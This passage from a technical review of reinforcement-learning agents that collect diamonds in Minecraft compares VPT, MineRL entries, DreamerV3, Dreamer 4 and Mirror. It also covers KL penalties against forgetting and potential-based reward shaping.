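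The machine as printed also mistakenly attaches the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond to the transition that happens when the agent collects wood. This looks like a typing error, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to correct it.

Two of their smaller experiments fit this account of discovery. In a task with two keys and two locked doors, the agent first learned to collect the intermediate rewards, and its success at the final goal rose sharply only once it could collect them reliably. In another task, the agent had to find a key in one of several rooms. GPT-4o's first reward machine for this task had too few rewards, and they were evidently too far apart for the agent to reach. A person suggested rewarding steps such as going through a door, and the revised machine worked.

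The evidence from Minecraft itself is less direct. Baker and colleagues and Hafner and colleagues both rewarded intermediate items in every run they compared, so we can't tell from their results how the same agents would have done with a reward only for the diamond. An older experiment by Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, has the same limitation, but it does compare two reward schedules.

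Three versions of an agent were trained on MineRL's diamond task with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The first version received MineRL's ordinary one-time rewards. The second received a reward for every unit of an item up to the number needed, and used a separately trained agent for each item. The third also replaced the learned crafting with fixed sequences of actions. Each version was trained five times, and every run was tested on 200 episodes.

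| Version | Average score | Average in the best run | Highest score in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time item rewards | 3.8 | 5.4 | 35 |
| Rewards per unit, one agent per item | 4.5 | 5.4 | 99 |
| The same, with scripted crafting | 33.5 | 41.4 | 547 |

The highest scores match running totals of MineRL's rewards. An agent scores 35 for obtaining every rewarded item up to cobblestone, 99 if it also obtains the stone pickaxe and furnace, and 547 for everything except the diamond. An average score of 3.8 is only slightly more than the reward for a log and planks.

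Rewarding extra units made no clear difference to the average, which rose by less than the variation between runs. That is unsurprising, since a reward for a third iron ingot can't help an agent that rarely gets beyond planks. Kanervisto and colleagues didn't test the new rewards without the separate agents, so the small improvement may have had another cause.

The average rose more than sevenfold with scripted crafting, because an agent that had the materials no longer had to find the right sequence of crafting actions by chance. Logs also became easier to gather because the agent chose an action only once every eight frames, so each log took about eight attack choices in a row instead of 60. If the agent had even odds of attacking at each choice, as in VPT's estimate, its chance of getting a log would rise from 1 in 2^60 to 1 in 256.

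## VPT: item rewards on top of human imitation

Scripted crafting makes items easier to reach by simplifying the controls, but VPT keeps them hard. The agent sees the game as a 128 by 128 pixel image and acts through a keyboard and mouse, so to craft something it has to drag items around a grid or click through the recipe book. Baker and colleagues instead changed the starting policy by training the agent to imitate people before rewarding it for items.

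### Three phases of training

Training an agent to imitate players requires a record of which keys they pressed, which online videos don't include. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded contractors' screens together with their keypresses and mouse movements. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings it hadn't trained on. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, filtered from 270,000 hours by removing, for example, clips with a streamer's face in the corner.

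With these labels, they trained a policy, called the foundation model, to predict a player's next action from the video so far. Its training used no rewards, but it learned many ordinary Minecraft behaviors, such as chopping down trees, hunting animals, swimming and taking items from village chests. It also makes crafting tables, though only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

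The second phase continued the imitation training on a narrower set of videos. Baker and colleagues searched the video descriptions for phrases such as "episode 1" and "new world" and kept the first five minutes of each matching video, about 3,000 hours of footage. The resulting policy, which they call the early-game model, gathered about four times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before, but it showed no new skills.

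The agent earned item rewards only in the third phase. It played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes in six days, using 80 graphics processors for learning and more than 56,000 ordinary processors, mostly to run the game. That is about 233,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the videos. To save computing power, Baker and colleagues used a network with 248 million weights for this phase, half the size of their main foundation model.

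### Four runs with the same rewards

Baker and colleagues compared four training runs. All four used the reward schedule described earlier, but they differed in their starting policy and in whether training included a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from drifting from that policy.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average return | Items the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
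| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to furnaces and iron ore |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Every item, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

(The last return is a ceiling worked out from the schedule, which gives one point at the cap for each of those four items.)

The agent that started from a random policy never learned to gather logs reliably. The sticks it occasionally collected came from breaking leaves. So item rewards alone were not enough, at least with these controls and this amount of training.

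An agent that starts by imitating people earns rewards to learn from almost at once. At 0.19 crafting tables per hour, the foundation model would make one in about every 32 ten-minute episodes. Training ran for about 4,000 rounds of roughly 350 episodes each, so an agent starting from the foundation model would earn the reward for about 11 tables in its first round, and one starting from the early-game model would earn it for about 28. These figures are rough because the published rate comes from hour-long episodes and the larger network.

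The run from the foundation model stopped progressing just before smelting. The online videos include people using furnaces, so the policy may have learned something about how to use them. Baker and colleagues think its chance of smelting an ingot was still too low, even when it had the materials. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead blame false crafting, in which the agent earns an item's reward without making the item. But they say this run failed before the wooden pickaxe, which is hard to reconcile with the furnaces and iron ore in the original results.

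Starting from the early-game model nearly doubled the return, from 13 to 25. This is a little surprising because the extra imitation covered only the first five minutes of play and taught the policy no new items. One plausible explanation, which Baker and colleagues didn't test, is that an agent that makes tables and tools sooner has more chances to try smelting before it loses whatever it learned about furnaces from the videos.

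Baker and colleagues also tried starting from a policy that imitated about 420 hours of recorded play in which contractors built a basic house, often making stone tools on the way. This policy could make wooden and stone tools before it received any rewards, so it started further along the tech tree than the early-game model. In preliminary experiments, its return rose faster at first. But the early-game model overtook it slightly after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron, so they chose the early-game model for the main runs.

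Each of these results comes from a single training run, because the experiments were expensive. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning usually varies little from run to run, but reinforcement learning can vary a lot. The gap between a return of 4 or less and one of 25 is probably too large to be luck, though the early-game model's slight lead over the house-building model could easily be due to chance.

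With imitation alone, the early-game model obtained logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. After reinforcement learning with item rewards and the KL penalty, it learned to obtain every later item in the sequence.

### Forgetting a skill before it earns a reward

Catastrophic forgetting is a risk here because reinforcement learning adjusts the same network weights that hold what the agent learned from video. At first, the agent earns rewards only for early items such as logs and planks, so training changes the weights to make those items more likely. These changes may also damage the agent's ability to use a furnace. The agent isn't smelting anything yet, so the damage doesn't lower its return and training doesn't correct it. The skill may be gone by the time the agent has iron ore and a furnace.

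The KL penalty is meant to preserve later skills, such as smelting, until they start to earn rewards. It adds this term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = ρ × KL(π_pt, π_θ)

Here π_pt is a frozen copy of the starting policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In a given situation, it is

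KL(π_pt, π_θ) = the sum over all actions a of π_pt(a) × ln(π_pt(a) / π_θ(a))

which is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability.

Suppose the agent is at a furnace and the starting policy has a 10% chance of putting in the ore and a 90% chance of doing something else. If training cuts the 10% to 1%, the divergence is 0.14. If it cuts it to 0.01%, the divergence is 0.60, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 10% gives a divergence of only 0.07. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from abandoning things that people do, while leaving it freer to do more of something they do rarely.

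Baker and colleagues found that a large ρ kept the agent from pursuing rewards properly, while a small one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after every round:

ρ after n rounds = 0.2 × 0.9995^n

At this rate, ρ halves about every 1,400 rounds. The penalty would eventually fade away and leave the agent free to maximise its return, even if its play no longer resembled a human's. But after the 4,000 rounds of training, ρ was still about 0.027, or 14% of its starting value, so the final agent was under some pressure to play like the early-game model.

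The KL penalty also guides exploration. Many reinforcement-learning agents receive an entropy bonus, which rewards them for choosing actions more randomly. VPT's controls allow 8,461 button combinations, excluding mouse movement, so random choices rarely make progress. When an agent estimates that its options are equally valuable, the KL penalty pushes it toward what a person might do. OpenAI's main reason for starting from human play is that imitating people is likely to be a much better way to explore than acting at random.

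### How strong is the evidence for forgetting?

Without the KL penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, when it could obtain only the same four items as the early-game model. In the run with the penalty, the penalty's coefficient ρ was still at about 87% of its starting value at that point. Baker and colleagues conclude that the agent without the penalty probably forgot how to make items like wooden pickaxes while learning to gather logs and craft planks.

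This fits the results, but the comparison changed more than the agent's protection against forgetting. Removing the penalty also removed the guidance it gave the agent's exploration, and the published settings don't mention an entropy bonus to replace it. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also about a seventh of the rate in the other runs. Baker and colleagues chose it as the best of five rates they tried, because at the standard rate the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, but the lower rate may also have slowed its progress. A more direct test would have been to give the stalled agent the materials for a wooden pickaxe and see whether it was worse at making one than the early-game model.

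Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, ran a similar test in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. Their starting policy had imitated a skilled rule-based program and scored just over 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, while training with a KL penalty raised its score to over 10,000. During training, they also placed the agent directly on deeper levels it rarely reached on its own. Its performance there fell rapidly under ordinary training, but the penalty prevented this on the fourth level. Ordinary training also erased the agent's ability to solve a puzzle level that helps only later in the game, much as a Minecraft agent could lose the ability to smelt before smelting earns any reward.

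Wołczyk and colleagues found that the penalty failed completely in the game Montezuma's Revenge and in a series of robot-arm tasks, where the starting policy had learned only the later part of the task. They computed the penalty in the situations the agent met during training, so in the early part of the task it pushed the agent to copy a policy that had never learned to handle that part. VPT's starting policies were trained on thousands of hours of people beginning a new world, so Minecraft is closer to the NetHack case.

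Other evidence on the penalty is mixed. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) trained VPT-based policies to collect particular Minecraft items and also found the penalty important, even though most of the network's weights stayed fixed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, reports that removing the penalty improved results, also with much of the network frozen. It suggests that the penalty kept the robot from adapting to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its earlier training. The penalty seems to help when the starting policy has useful skills that the agent hasn't yet had a chance to use, and to hinder learning when the starting policy is a poor guide.

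VPT's penalty probably did more to delay forgetting than to prevent it. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on an agent that follows instructions given as gameplay videos, compares VPT before and after reinforcement learning. The final agent had lost the ability to do most tasks that don't lead to a diamond, and the version trained only by imitation was better at exploring. Item rewards preserve only the skills that help earn them, so once the penalty weakens, little in the training preserves the others. This may not matter to someone who wants only diamonds.

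### Many diamonds, few diamond pickaxes

The next table compares the final agent with the contractors, all within ten minutes of play. The last two rows follow from the others.

| Result | VPT | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Made an iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Collected a diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Made a diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |
| Found a diamond after making an iron pickaxe | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 4 |
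| Made a diamond pickaxe after finding a diamond | About 1 in 8 | 4 in 5 |

*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the trained network's inner workings, gives similar rates for the agent of about 80%, 20% and 2%.

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. It mines diamonds more often than the contractors only because it makes iron pickaxes more often. Once they have an iron pickaxe, both find a diamond about a quarter of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it trained for ten-minute episodes, whereas the contractors had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and so had less reason to hurry during the first ten.

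After getting its first diamond, the agent is much less likely than the contractors to go on to make a diamond pickaxe. If it had done so as often as they did, it would have made one in about 16% of episodes instead of 2.5%.

The agent may run out of time. If it finds its first diamond after nine and a half minutes, it has only 30 seconds left to do everything else. The contractors' results cover the same ten minutes, but those who found diamonds within that limit may have had more time left. Baker and colleagues don't report when the agent usually finds its first diamond, so this is hard to judge.

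The need for three diamonds is another possible obstacle, since an agent that moves on after finding one can't make the pickaxe, but the average return weakly suggests that this isn't the main problem. Items before the diamond are worth at most 24 points per episode. If a fifth of episodes lack the iron pickaxe, which is worth 4 points, these items average at most 23.2 points. A return of 25 then leaves at least 1.8 points for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. The pickaxes account for about 0.2 points (2.5% of 8), so diamonds account for at least 1.6. At 8/3 points each, that is 0.6 diamonds per episode, or about three for every episode in which the agent finds any.

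This estimate is uncertain. If the true return were 24.5 instead of 25, the estimate would fall from three diamonds to about two. A few very large hauls could also raise the average even if most successful episodes yielded only one diamond. But if the agent often has enough diamonds, something else is holding it back. It also needs two sticks and a crafting table, which it may have left behind or may lack the wood to replace.

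The reward schedule doesn't seem to discourage the agent from making the pickaxe. The agent earns 8 points for it, the same as for three more diamonds, and has already been rewarded for the diamonds it uses up. Diamond rewards have no cap, so the agent could keep mining instead, but it is unlikely to find three more diamonds faster than it could craft a pickaxe from materials it already has.

A lack of practice seems more likely to matter. Even the final agent earns the reward for a diamond pickaxe in only one episode out of 40, so it has few chances to learn from it. Imitation probably helps little, because the early-game videos stop after five minutes, long before most players have diamonds. The remaining KL penalty pulls the agent towards a policy trained on hardly any examples of people making a diamond pickaxe.

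Baker and colleagues did not run an ablation (a comparison that changes one factor at a time) to separate these explanations. Longer episodes would show whether the agent runs out of time. Starting it with three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table would show whether it can craft the pickaxe at all.

The preliminary experiments with equal base rewards can't show how much the schedule matters either, because they also started ρ at 0.4 instead of 0.2 and used three times the learning rate of the main runs.

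## MineRL entries, DreamerV3 and later agents

VPT trained on item rewards for about 1.4 million episodes. Teams in the MineRL Diamond competitions had far less practice. The organisers limited each agent to eight million frames of play, which is about 111 hours at 20 frames per second, or 444 episodes if each one runs for the full 15 minutes. In 2021 they added a second track without this limit, and agents in that track obtained the only diamonds in the three years of the contest.

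### The competition rules

The organisers wanted methods that learn quickly and would work outside Minecraft. To make up for the limited practice, they supplied recordings of human play, with 60 million frames, or about 830 hours, in the 2020 contest. Finalists handed in only their training code. The organisers then trained each agent from scratch on their own machines, after changing the game in ways the teams hadn't seen. In 2019, for example, they gave the blocks new textures.

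The rules also limited how much knowledge of Minecraft a team could write into its agent. In 2019 a team could not program its agent to change behaviour after collecting a certain number of logs, according to Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The 2020 rules banned hand-made rewards, and in 2021 this ban applied only to the research track. The new intro track allowed scripts, hand-made rewards and unlimited training, but teams could not modify the game itself, according to Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*.

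### What the winning scores amount to

The table compares each winner's average item reward per episode with the running total of MineRL's rewards. That total is 35 after cobblestone, 67 after the stone pickaxe, 99 after the furnace, and 547 after the iron pickaxe.

| Contest | Winner | Average score | Nearest stage | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 61.61 | Just short of a stone pickaxe | None |
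| 2020 | HelloWorld | 39.55 | Just past cobblestone | None |
| 2021, research track | X3 | 76.97 | Between a stone pickaxe and a furnace | None |
| 2021, intro track | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | Past an iron pickaxe | 21 of 100 |

HelloWorld originally came second in 2020. A team called cit-ec.de scored 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules.

These stages describe averages, and a few good episodes can raise an average a lot. CDS's best episode in 2019 got well beyond a stone pickaxe, reaching what Milani and colleagues call the "penultimate prerequisite item", which taken literally is an iron ingot. An average does limit how often an agent could have reached a later item, though. X3 can't have made an iron pickaxe in more than 14% of its research-track episodes, because at 547 points each, a higher share would have put its average above 76.97.

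WinOrGoHome's agent, the intro-track winner, obtained a diamond in 21 of its 100 episodes. Those episodes earned 1,571 points each, which leaves an average of about 400 for the other 79. An episode that stops at an iron ingot earns at most 291 points, so at least 34 of those 79 must have included an iron pickaxe. Counting the diamond episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in at least 55 episodes.

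The 2019 results also show roughly what item rewards can do in eight million samples without human data. karolisram's agent, trained with PPO and no recordings, averaged 7.87 points, about enough for a log, planks and a stick. mc_rl's agent learned entirely from the recordings and came second with an average of 42.41. CDS used both recordings and item rewards, and won. The teams differed in many other ways, but with so few samples, human play was clearly more useful than item rewards alone.

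### One policy per item

The top four teams in 2019 all used hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several sub-policies, each for part of the task, and a method for choosing between them. The strongest entries divided the task according to the items on the tech tree.

Kanervisto and colleagues say this approach is appealing because important events are rare. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to craft a table, put it down, face it and choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once in an episode of up to 18,000 steps. The reward comes immediately, but the agent sees few examples of it, and each depends on several earlier steps. In the 2021 research track, success rates fell sharply at this item.

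Separate sub-policies probably help because each network trains on a different part of the task. When a network imitates whole episodes, most of its data is walking, chopping and digging, so missing a single crafting action adds little to its training error. That action is a much larger share of the data for a sub-policy trained only on the short stretch before a wooden pickaxe. Separate networks also can't overwrite each other's skills, which reduces catastrophic forgetting.

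HelloWorld split each episode into stages according to the item rewards its agent, SEIHAI, had accumulated so far, and trained one sub-policy per stage. The team tried several learning algorithms for each stage and kept the best. Another learned policy chose the sub-policy at every step. The item rewards thus marked the stages as well as providing incentives, and the team didn't have to write any rules about logs or pickaxes. Guss and colleagues describe at least two other teams that divided the task by reward in a similar way in 2020.

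CDS's method, ForgER, dealt with the different problem of how long to keep learning from people. It stored the human recordings separately from the agent's own experience and adjusted the proportion of training examples drawn from each. X3's agent, JueWu-MC, had one policy that learned to switch between sub-tasks and others that learned to carry them out. It combined imitation of the recordings with self-imitation, in which an agent learns from its own more successful attempts.

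Another entry, JBR_HSE, suggests that it matters where the task is divided. The team cut the recordings into equal lengths of time, trained a sub-policy on each piece and scored only 10.33 in 2021. A piece cut this way can begin halfway through one item and end halfway through the next. The team instead blamed the low score on a trade-off in which longer pieces made better sub-policies but used up practice that the policy choosing between them needed.

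With enough training, an agent didn't need the hierarchy. WinOrGoHome's intro-track agent was a single policy trained with PPO on about 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research-track limit. The team gave it 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed a more elaborate set of item rewards. Because the team changed so many things at once, it's unclear from this result how much the rewards contributed.

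X3 came second in the intro track by scripting everything except chopping trees. The team reported an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%. Those rates imply an average of at least 485 points, more than the team's official score of 442.38, so the rates must be rounded or come from other runs.

### How DreamerV3 practises in its own model

DreamerV3 learns more from each frame by training a world model, a network that predicts what follows an action. In the 2025 Nature version of their paper, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that the same algorithm beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. They didn't tune it for Minecraft.

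The world model works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses what the agent observes into a short code.
2. A memory combines the previous code with the action the agent took.
3. A predictor uses the memory to guess the next code, so the model can carry on without the game.
4. Other predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode will continue.

During training, a decoder also learns to reconstruct the original image from the code, which forces the code to keep the visible details. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance suffered much more when they stopped the model learning from reconstruction than when they stopped it learning from rewards and values. Reconstruction is useful when rewards are as rare as they are in Minecraft, because it lets the model learn from every frame.

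Inside the model, a network called the actor learns to choose actions, with help from the critic's estimates of later returns. Training starts from a remembered situation, and the actor plays out a short imagined sequence. Working backward from the end, the algorithm calculates a target for each step:

target = predicted reward + γ × (0.05 × critic's estimate + 0.95 × next step's target)

If the model predicts that the episode has ended, nothing after the reward counts towards the target. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead to higher ones.

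An agent can therefore practise many times from one real success. When it smelts its first iron ingot, it stores that moment in a memory of the last five million steps and can start many imagined attempts from it. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on 32 remembered steps for every new one. But the model can learn to predict a reward reliably only after the agent has received it, so the agent still has to get its first ingot through exploration.

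Sparse rewards create another difficulty, because the actor is also encouraged to vary its actions. Many algorithms rescale their learning signals to a standard size. When there are almost no rewards, this blows up random errors until they drown out the encouragement to explore. DreamerV3 instead divides returns by

max(1, S)

where S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Large returns shrink, but small ones stay small, and the agent keeps exploring until it finds something worth pursuing.

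### DreamerV3's results in Minecraft

DreamerV3 earned one point per item in episodes that ended after 30 minutes or at death. It chose from a single list of actions, which included crafting an item in one step. Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, and the software made jumping easier by holding the jump key down for 200 milliseconds.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3 with different random seeds, each for 100 million steps. At 20 steps per second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days, although they report it as about 100 days. They compared DreamerV3 with PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, three established algorithms that don't use a world model, and tuned Rainbow and IMPALA for Minecraft.

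All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond during training, while no run of the other algorithms did. Yet at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. Both results are possible because a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,777 episodes. Even if the chance of a diamond were only 0.1% in each episode, a run would have about a 94% chance of finding one. Finding a diamond in every run therefore shows that DreamerV3 can discover the whole sequence, but not that it can repeat it reliably.

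After 100 million steps, the average returns were 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Hafner and colleagues also plotted success rates for each item. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the rates after about 10 million steps, read from that plot, with those of its own agent, Mirror, which learns without item rewards.

| Item | DreamerV3 | IMPALA | Rainbow | PPO | Mirror |
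|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 95.0% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 99.2% |
| Planks | 95.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Stick | 94.6% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Crafting table | 91.3% | 61.8% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 99.2% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 76.9% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 51.2% | 94.5% |
| Cobblestone | 67.4% | 31.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 57.0% |
| Stone pickaxe | 39.5% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% |
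| Furnace | 51.7% | 18.9% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 53.1% |
| Iron ore | 12.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 22.7% |
| Iron ingot | 7.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At this point, all four reward-trained agents made furnaces more often than stone pickaxes, although only the pickaxe lets them mine iron ore. Both items earn one point, so the reward does not favor the pickaxe. A furnace takes more cobblestone but no sticks, which may make it easier to craft for an agent that has spent its sticks on a wooden pickaxe.

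DreamerV3 also made an iron pickaxe in only about a quarter of the episodes in which it had an ingot. This may be partly because the second and third ingots earned no reward, though finding enough ore and smelting it also take time.

Ten million steps is early in DreamerV3's training. The rates in its column add up to an average of 6.3 items, compared with a return of 9.1 at the end. PPO was slightly ahead of Rainbow and IMPALA after 10 million steps but had fallen behind both by 100 million.

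DreamerV3 trained without human data or a designed curriculum, but people chose the twelve milestone items and simplified the controls. WinOrGoHome had already used reinforcement learning to find diamonds, and found them far more often than DreamerV3 did, but with more hand-designed help and 25 times as many frames. DreamerV3's main advance was to find diamonds with a general-purpose algorithm and far fewer frames.

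### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 builds a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practises inside it, without playing the real game during learning. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, a learned reward model detects when the agent has completed a task, even in scenes generated by the world model. The world model runs fast enough on a single graphics processor for a person to play inside it.

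This removes the discovery problem in its original form. DreamerV3 has to obtain an iron ingot by chance before it can practise making one, whereas Dreamer 4's recordings already show people smelting iron. Dreamer 4 still trains on rewards for intermediate tasks, but it doesn't have to earn them in the game first.

Dreamer 4 also receives the tech tree through its instructions. During evaluation, it is given a fixed sequence of 25 tasks, so it doesn't have to work out which item comes next. Ryu and colleagues report that it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes. It used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, and episodes continued after death.

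### Mirror and learning without item rewards

Mirror uses no rewards, and its main version learns without records of which keys people pressed. A video planner, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of human play, generates a short video of what a skilled player might do next. A second network, the video-to-action model, predicts which actions would produce that video.

The video-to-action model starts with no information about the controls. The agent tries to follow a plan, usually fails at first, and records its actions and the resulting frames. The model learns from these records which actions produced which frames, so even failed attempts provide correct examples. As the model improves, the agent follows plans more closely and reaches later items, where it collects new examples.

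An agent that doesn't yet know how to break a block fails at first, but the planner keeps generating videos of the block breaking. Random variation in the agent's actions eventually produces the right one, and the model learns from it. An item reward can reinforce an action only after the agent has obtained the item, while a video plan gives the agent something to aim for beforehand.

After about 10 million steps, or 140 hours of play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 11 of 128 episodes (8.6%) under DreamerV3's time limit and death rule, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3. Given that sample size, Mirror's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, which is still well above DreamerV3's rate. Neither agent found a diamond at this stage, but 128 episodes are too few to rule out a rate like the 0.4% that DreamerV3 eventually reached.

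Mirror did this with harder controls, the ordinary keyboard and mouse, but it started with far more knowledge of the game. Besides using the human videos, Ryu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the agent's inventory, works backward from the diamond through the recipes, and gives the video planner the next item as a text prompt. They also used the game's logs to find the parts of the recordings in which people obtained each item. Mirror therefore uses no item rewards, but it still relies on a human-made list of milestones.

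The agent's training episodes also had deadlines for reaching a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and three pieces of iron ore, and some began from saved worlds in which the agent already had a stone pickaxe. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines could favour successful attempts, but argue that the effect was small because the deadlines were loose. At least 92% of the milestones that the agent reached came in time.

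Mirror's developers attribute the missing diamonds mainly to the video planner. The recordings include 153 hours of people gathering cobblestone but only 9.5 hours of the diamond stage, and an imperfect agent gets into situations that human players rarely do. To test this, they replaced the planner with VPT's trained agent, which played ahead in a copy of the game and showed Mirror the frames but not the actions. Mirror then found diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. This supports their explanation, but VPT's agent had learned from item rewards, so Mirror benefited from them indirectly in this test.

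Ryu and colleagues also trained a version of the video-to-action model on recordings that included people's keypresses. Without any practice in the game, it obtained a diamond in 5.5% of 60-minute episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. This rate is again based on few successes, seven in 128 episodes.

### Why one ranking won't work

The agents differ in what they learned from, how long they had to find a diamond, and how hard the game was to control.

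| Agent | Experience used for learning | Test episodes | Crafting and mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL research entries | Up to 111 hours of practice, usually with human recordings | 15 minutes, ending at death | One-step crafting |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of online video, then 233,000 hours of practice | 10 minutes, continuing after death | Ordinary controls |
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of practice | 30 minutes, ending at death | One-step crafting and faster mining |
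| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours of recorded play | 60 minutes, continuing after death | Ordinary controls |
| Mirror | 3,000 hours of video, then 140 hours of practice | 60 minutes, continuing after death | Ordinary controls |

Mirror's results show how much an episode's rules can affect the success rate. It made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of its full 60-minute episodes. When Ryu and colleagues cut the same episodes off at 30 minutes or the first death to match DreamerV3's rules, the rate fell to 8.6%.

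VPT's finished agent is probably better at finding diamonds than Dreamer 4's. It found one in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, while Dreamer 4's agent did so in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes. Both used ordinary controls and continued after death. This doesn't show that VPT is the better learning method, because its agent also had 233,000 hours of practice in the game and Dreamer 4's had none.

DreamerV3 and VPT are harder to compare. VPT had less time per episode and harder controls, but it could continue after dying and had learned from human play. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 trained on one graphics processor for nine days, while VPT trained on 720 for the same time. VPT's reinforcement learning used 80 for six days, so the figure of 720 seems to reflect the computing needed to learn from video.

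## When item rewards change the best policy

Training on item rewards pushes an agent towards the policy that earns the most item reward, which may not be the policy that finds the most diamonds. A method known since 1999 adds rewards without ever changing which policy is best, and comparing item rewards with it shows what item rewards do change.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Careless shaping can make the real goal not worth reaching. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 points at a goal a few moves to the right. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right and then back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever, so without discounting, it earns more by never reaching the goal.

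Extra rewards changed the best policy in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

The fix in Klassen's example is to subtract 3 points for every move to the left. Moving right and back then gives a total of −2 points, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

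Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential, Φ (phi), which is a function that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this kind of reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each position to the right.

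Adding up the extra rewards, each with its usual discount, shows why the rule works:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γ^n Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

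Klassen's slides also give a proof that works action by action. Let Q(s, a) be the best average return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × best Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward for the step and the average is over the states that might come next. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + F + γ × best (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

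This is the same equation with r + F as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. This matters in practice because trained agents are rarely optimal.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of extra reward preserves the best policy in every environment. A different reward can still preserve it in a particular environment, but the designer has to know something about that environment to be sure. In Minecraft, the tech tree provides some of that knowledge.

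### What happens at the end of an episode

Because Minecraft episodes end, the term γ^n Φ(sₙ) doesn't vanish. It depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on the agent's actions.

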